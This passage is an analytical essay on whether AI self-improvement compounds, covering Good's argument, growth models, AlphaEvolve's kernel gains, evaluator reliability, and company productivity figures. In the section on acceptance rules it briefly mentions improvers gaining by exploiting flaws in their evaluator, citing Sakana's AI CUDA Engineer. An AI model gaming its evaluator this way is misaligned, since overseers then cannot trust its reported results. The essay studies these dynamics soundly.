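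The transferred hyperagents still produced better task agents. When the researchers transferred the two parts separately, the meta agent accounted for nearly all of the benefit. Skill at reviewing papers therefore can't explain the result, since that skill belongs to the task agent. The meta agents had added a lasting memory and a record of how earlier versions performed, both useful for improving almost any agent.

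The first meta agent was very simple, so in this experiment too the starting point was easy to improve. On Polyglot, hyperagents gained about as much as the Darwin machine did with its fixed procedure, so making the procedure editable brought no clear advantage in coding. The main experiments also kept the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the method of choosing parents fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

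## Whether improvements build on one another

A coding agent can raise its own score and then stop improving. For it to keep improving without help, each improvement has to make further ones easier to find, and this effect has to outweigh the added difficulty of finding more once the easy ones have been made. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that the effect is strong enough.

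### The argument for compounding

Applied to program improvers, the argument needs four premises:

1. The improver can change whatever limits it.
2. The changes make it better at improving programs, including itself.
3. Later gains do not shrink too fast.
4. The acceptance rule stays reliable as the improver changes.

If one of these fails, the gains may still be large, but they will level off or depend on people to keep them coming.

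Yampolskiy reports that Chalmers put the argument as a mathematical induction. If every system can build a slightly more capable one, then after enough generations the result is superintelligent. Chalmers assumes a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Without some such assumption the induction fails, because an endless series of improvements can add up to very little.

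### Gains that shrink, stay level or grow

Suppose an improver's first gain is 10 units and each later gain is *r* times the one before. After *n* rounds the total gain is 10(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*), or 10*n* if *r* is 1.

| *r* | First three gains | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1 | 65.1 | 99.5 | 100 |
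| 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 100 | 500 | none |
| 1.1 | 10, 11, 12.1 | 159 | 11,639 | none |

With *r* = 0.5, every version is better than the last, but the total gain approaches a limit of 20. With *r* = 1, growth is steady, and above 1 it accelerates. A small difference in *r* is hard to see in the first three gains but has a large effect by the fiftieth round.

The model doesn't specify how long each round takes. Suppose *r* is 0.9, the first round takes ten weeks, and each round takes 20% less time than the one before. The gain per week rises from 1 unit to 1.125 and then to 1.27, so progress speeds up. Yet the total gain can't pass 100 units, and it approaches that limit as the total time nears 50 weeks.

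The value of *r* also depends on the units. A program that reaches 2, 4 and then 8 times its original speed gains 1, 2 and then 4 times that speed, so *r* is 2. If we count doublings instead, it gains one each time and *r* is 1.

*r* can also change over time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) think AI will probably speed up some parts of AI development more than others, which would produce "growth spurts" that end when the other parts limit overall progress.

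Finally, the model leaves out outside inputs, such as new programmers and computers. With enough of both, progress can be fast even if *r* is close to 0. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. It can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even while it stays below 1.

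### A 23% gain that became 1%

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is a useful case for the first premise because it has worked on the software that trains its own language models. It keeps a database of programs, uses two of Google's Gemini models to edit them, and runs an automatic evaluator on each result (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). Good versions go back into the database, to be edited further or used as examples for later edits.

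One of AlphaEvolve's tasks was to speed up a kernel that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel splits each multiplication into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule to choose the size. Since the block size doesn't change the mathematics, the evaluator only had to measure running time. The researchers collected matrix shapes from real users of the kernel, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the other half for testing. The new rule sped up the kernel by an average of 23% over the rule experts had written, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

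The two figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time. If its running time fell by 23%, its share *f* satisfies 0.23 × *f* = 0.01, so *f* is 4.3%. If it ran at 1.23 times its old speed, its running time fell by 18.7%, and *f* is 5.3%. Novikov told VentureBeat that the team had improved the kernel's "practical running time" by 23%, so the first reading is more likely. The 1% saving is probably rounded from a value between 0.5% and 1.5%, so the true share could be from about 2% to 8%.

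This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that the parts of a job you don't speed up limit the gain on the whole. If the kernel took 4.3% of the training time, eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only that 4.3%. If AlphaEvolve could repeatedly cut the kernel's running time by 23%, the first three savings would be 1%, 0.77% and 0.59% of the original training time, as in the simple model with *r* = 0.77.

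An improver can avoid this by improving other parts. Fifty separate savings of 1% would together cut training time by 39%. AlphaEvolve worked on several parts of Google's computing system. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. It also sped up a kernel for attention, the central calculation in most language models, by 32% in one configuration.

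A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that engineers regularly used the agent in designing the next generation of TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The agent had also found better rules for deciding what data to keep in fast memory, in two days instead of months. It reduced the amount of data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage for each byte in the original request by 20%. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its large models. That gain is far bigger than 1%, but it doesn't improve the next version of AlphaEvolve, because Klarna's model isn't part of AlphaEvolve. All these figures come from Google and its customers.

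Some limits are also slow to change. Designing a chip often takes years, and editing a program doesn't produce more electricity. Cunningham and colleagues partly address this by including a loop in their model in which better AI can earn money that pays for more computers. But this loop depends on factories and power stations, and they expect it to be slower than one that depends only on software.

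### Whether a faster improver is a better one

A 1% cut in training time saves money but doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at proposing edits. Google would have to spend the savings on something that improves those proposals, such as a more capable Gemini. There is some evidence that a more capable model would help. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding fast ways to multiply matrices when Novikov and colleagues restricted it to a single small language model.

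However, the link is weak for a saving of this size. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. They estimate that ten times as much training compute (the calculation used to train a model) goes with about 15 more points. One per cent more compute would therefore add about 0.06 of a point. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from the much newer Claude Opus 4.8.

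The time people save may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cut kernel tuning from several months of work to days, while Google DeepMind (2025) says from weeks to days. Either way, the engineers could start on the next problem sooner. But Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say that such gains take months to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that the abilities that speed up AI research may be narrow, such as optimising code against a clear score, and could improve rapidly while broader abilities lag behind. Such a self-improver would satisfy the second premise for a while without getting better at anything most people want. The narrow abilities might also help only with narrow kinds of algorithmic progress, and the loop would then stall. The transfer of the meta agents in *Hyperagents* is some evidence that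 skill at improving can be fairly general, though only from a very simple starting point.

### Ceilings and closed systems

Later gains shrink if the improver approaches a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at 50% of the greatest possible efficiency, which can at most double in speed. Yampolskiy argues that some problems have such a ceiling by nature. Once a program plays checkers perfectly, more intelligence cannot make it play better. For other problems, if the usual assumptions of complexity theory are right, better solutions will eventually have to come from more hardware, and physics limits how much any hardware can compute.

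These limits are real, but we can infer little from them about the near future. Yampolskiy himself accepts that we are far from running out of matter to build computers with. And an improver that reaches the limit of how well checkers can be played can still work on something else.

Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist known for his work on data compression, proposed a limit that applies much sooner. Suppose an improver *P*₀ rewrites itself *n* times, with no outside input and no random choices, to produce *Pₙ*. Anyone can reconstruct *Pₙ* from *P*₀, the number *n*, and a fixed instruction to run the process *n* times. We can measure the information in a program by the length of the shortest description from which a computer can rebuild it. Since writing *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, *Pₙ* contains at most about log₂ *n* bits more than *P*₀, plus a small overhead. Apart from that overhead,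 a million rounds of self-improvement add at most about 20 bits, less than three characters of text.

The mathematics is right, but information in this sense is a poor measure of a program's usefulness. The lookup table for primes described earlier contains almost no more information than a short program that generates it, yet a program with the table answers far faster. An improver can therefore become much faster without gaining information. But in isolation it can learn only those facts about the world that can be worked out from *P*₀.

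Practical improvers take in outside information. AlphaEvolve timed its kernels on real chips, and its language models had learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Mahoney's argument still implies that an improver that needs new knowledge has to get it from experiments, users or data, which can be slow.

The history of technology gives a more practical reason to expect shrinking gains. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort, because good ideas get harder to find. A self-improving system could keep improving at a steady rate only if its growing ability supplied the extra effort.

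### Whether the acceptance rule keeps up

The fourth premise is easy to overlook because the other three are about the proposer. Suppose a useful change gains 10 units and a harmful one loses 30. If 5% of accepted changes are harmful, the average gain is 8 units. At 25%, the average is zero, and progress stops however good the proposer is. A stronger proposer can raise the share of harmful changes by finding more flaws in the evaluator, as with Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer.

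In some areas, the rule for accepting changes can stay the same while the proposer improves. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it. AlphaEvolve's changes to Google's systems were also fairly safe to accept. The rule for assigning jobs could only rank machines that were already suitable, measurements after its release agreed with the simulator, and human experts confirmed that the new attention code was correct for every input.

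But AlphaEvolve works only on problems with an automatic evaluator, and people can't check everything by hand. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Anthropic, reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company because its Claude models write code so quickly. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes too, so an acceptance rule can improve along with the proposer. In a retrospective test, however, this reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

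If gains do compound, we should therefore expect them to do so first in work that is easy to check, such as making a given program run faster.

### Figures from AI companies

Anthropic's article contains the most detailed public figures on how far AI has sped up AI development at one company.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup of a small model's training code | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
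| Share of merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May 2026) |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 1 (2024, as the baseline) | 8 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26% (six months earlier) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Model's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

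In the first row, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while passing the same checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The models' speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times, which shows that newer models are much better at this kind of optimisation. However, Anthropic warns that this should not be read as a speedup of real training, and that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve, for example, gained 23% on a kernel that experts had already tuned.

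The other rows also need to be read with caution. Anthropic says that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. A Claude model judged both the coding sessions and the next steps. The last row covers 129 cases in which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

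In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Producing more doesn't speed up research by the same factor. If writing code takes up half of a project and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster.

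Companies also have reasons to publish impressive numbers. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its article appeared. But Anthropic also used the article to argue that the world should have the option of a pause, which would not obviously attract investors.

Anthropic was more modest in its formal assessment, the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers, and did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. The blogger thezvi objects in *Claude Opus 5* that models now reach the top of the tests for autonomous work, so the conclusion rests on the company's judgement.

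In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A later OpenAI chart, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Presumably the researchers find this worth the money, but the figures measure how much AI they use, not how much faster their research goes.

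Measurements from outside the companies are scarcer. In a 2026 survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers in a wider range of jobs also self-reported gains, of 1.4 to 2 times. METR also measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. According to Anthropic, this length now doubles about every four months, down from every seven. Training compute and the number of people working on models have also been growing quickly, so we can't conclude that AI caused the acceleration.

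### Estimating the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists at universities and research organisations, try to calculate whether the loop sustains itself. Their test is whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. It would if

*return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1*

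Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows a 1% change in another. Their product corresponds to *r*. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, models become more capable and add to the research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient again. The product is this second efficiency gain, in per cent.

They set the first term to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They take the third term from the relation between compute and the Epoch index, which gives 6.5 when they define capability as the exponential of the index. The second term must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

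To estimate the actual figure, they start from Anthropic's fourfold gain, which they think is very likely an overestimate. If AI gave no help in February 2025 and a fourfold gain 16 points later, each point added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first term. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, from 2026, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year when we count every part of model development. The table repeats their calculation with both rates and with METR's survey figures.

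| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Gain per point | Product if efficiency triples yearly | Product if it rises tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (METR's survey, low end) | 2% | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times (METR's survey, high end) | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's poll) | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the two highest figures exceeds 1. Even that result is doubtful, because the last column still assumes that research effort triples each year. If the extra spending on AI has made research effort grow faster, the return to research is lower.

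On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If the gain was 1.5 times after the first ten points and four times after the next six, each of those last six points would have been worth 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value of a point to have increased, so the present figure could be higher than 9% even if the average is right.

In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's writers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several reasons an acceleration could fade, including shortages of data, compute and experiments, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

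Better data could narrow the range considerably. Nobody outside the companies knows how their research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI models. There is also hardly any direct evidence on the middle term, which a randomised trial would measure by giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one. To find out whether experiments hold back research, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
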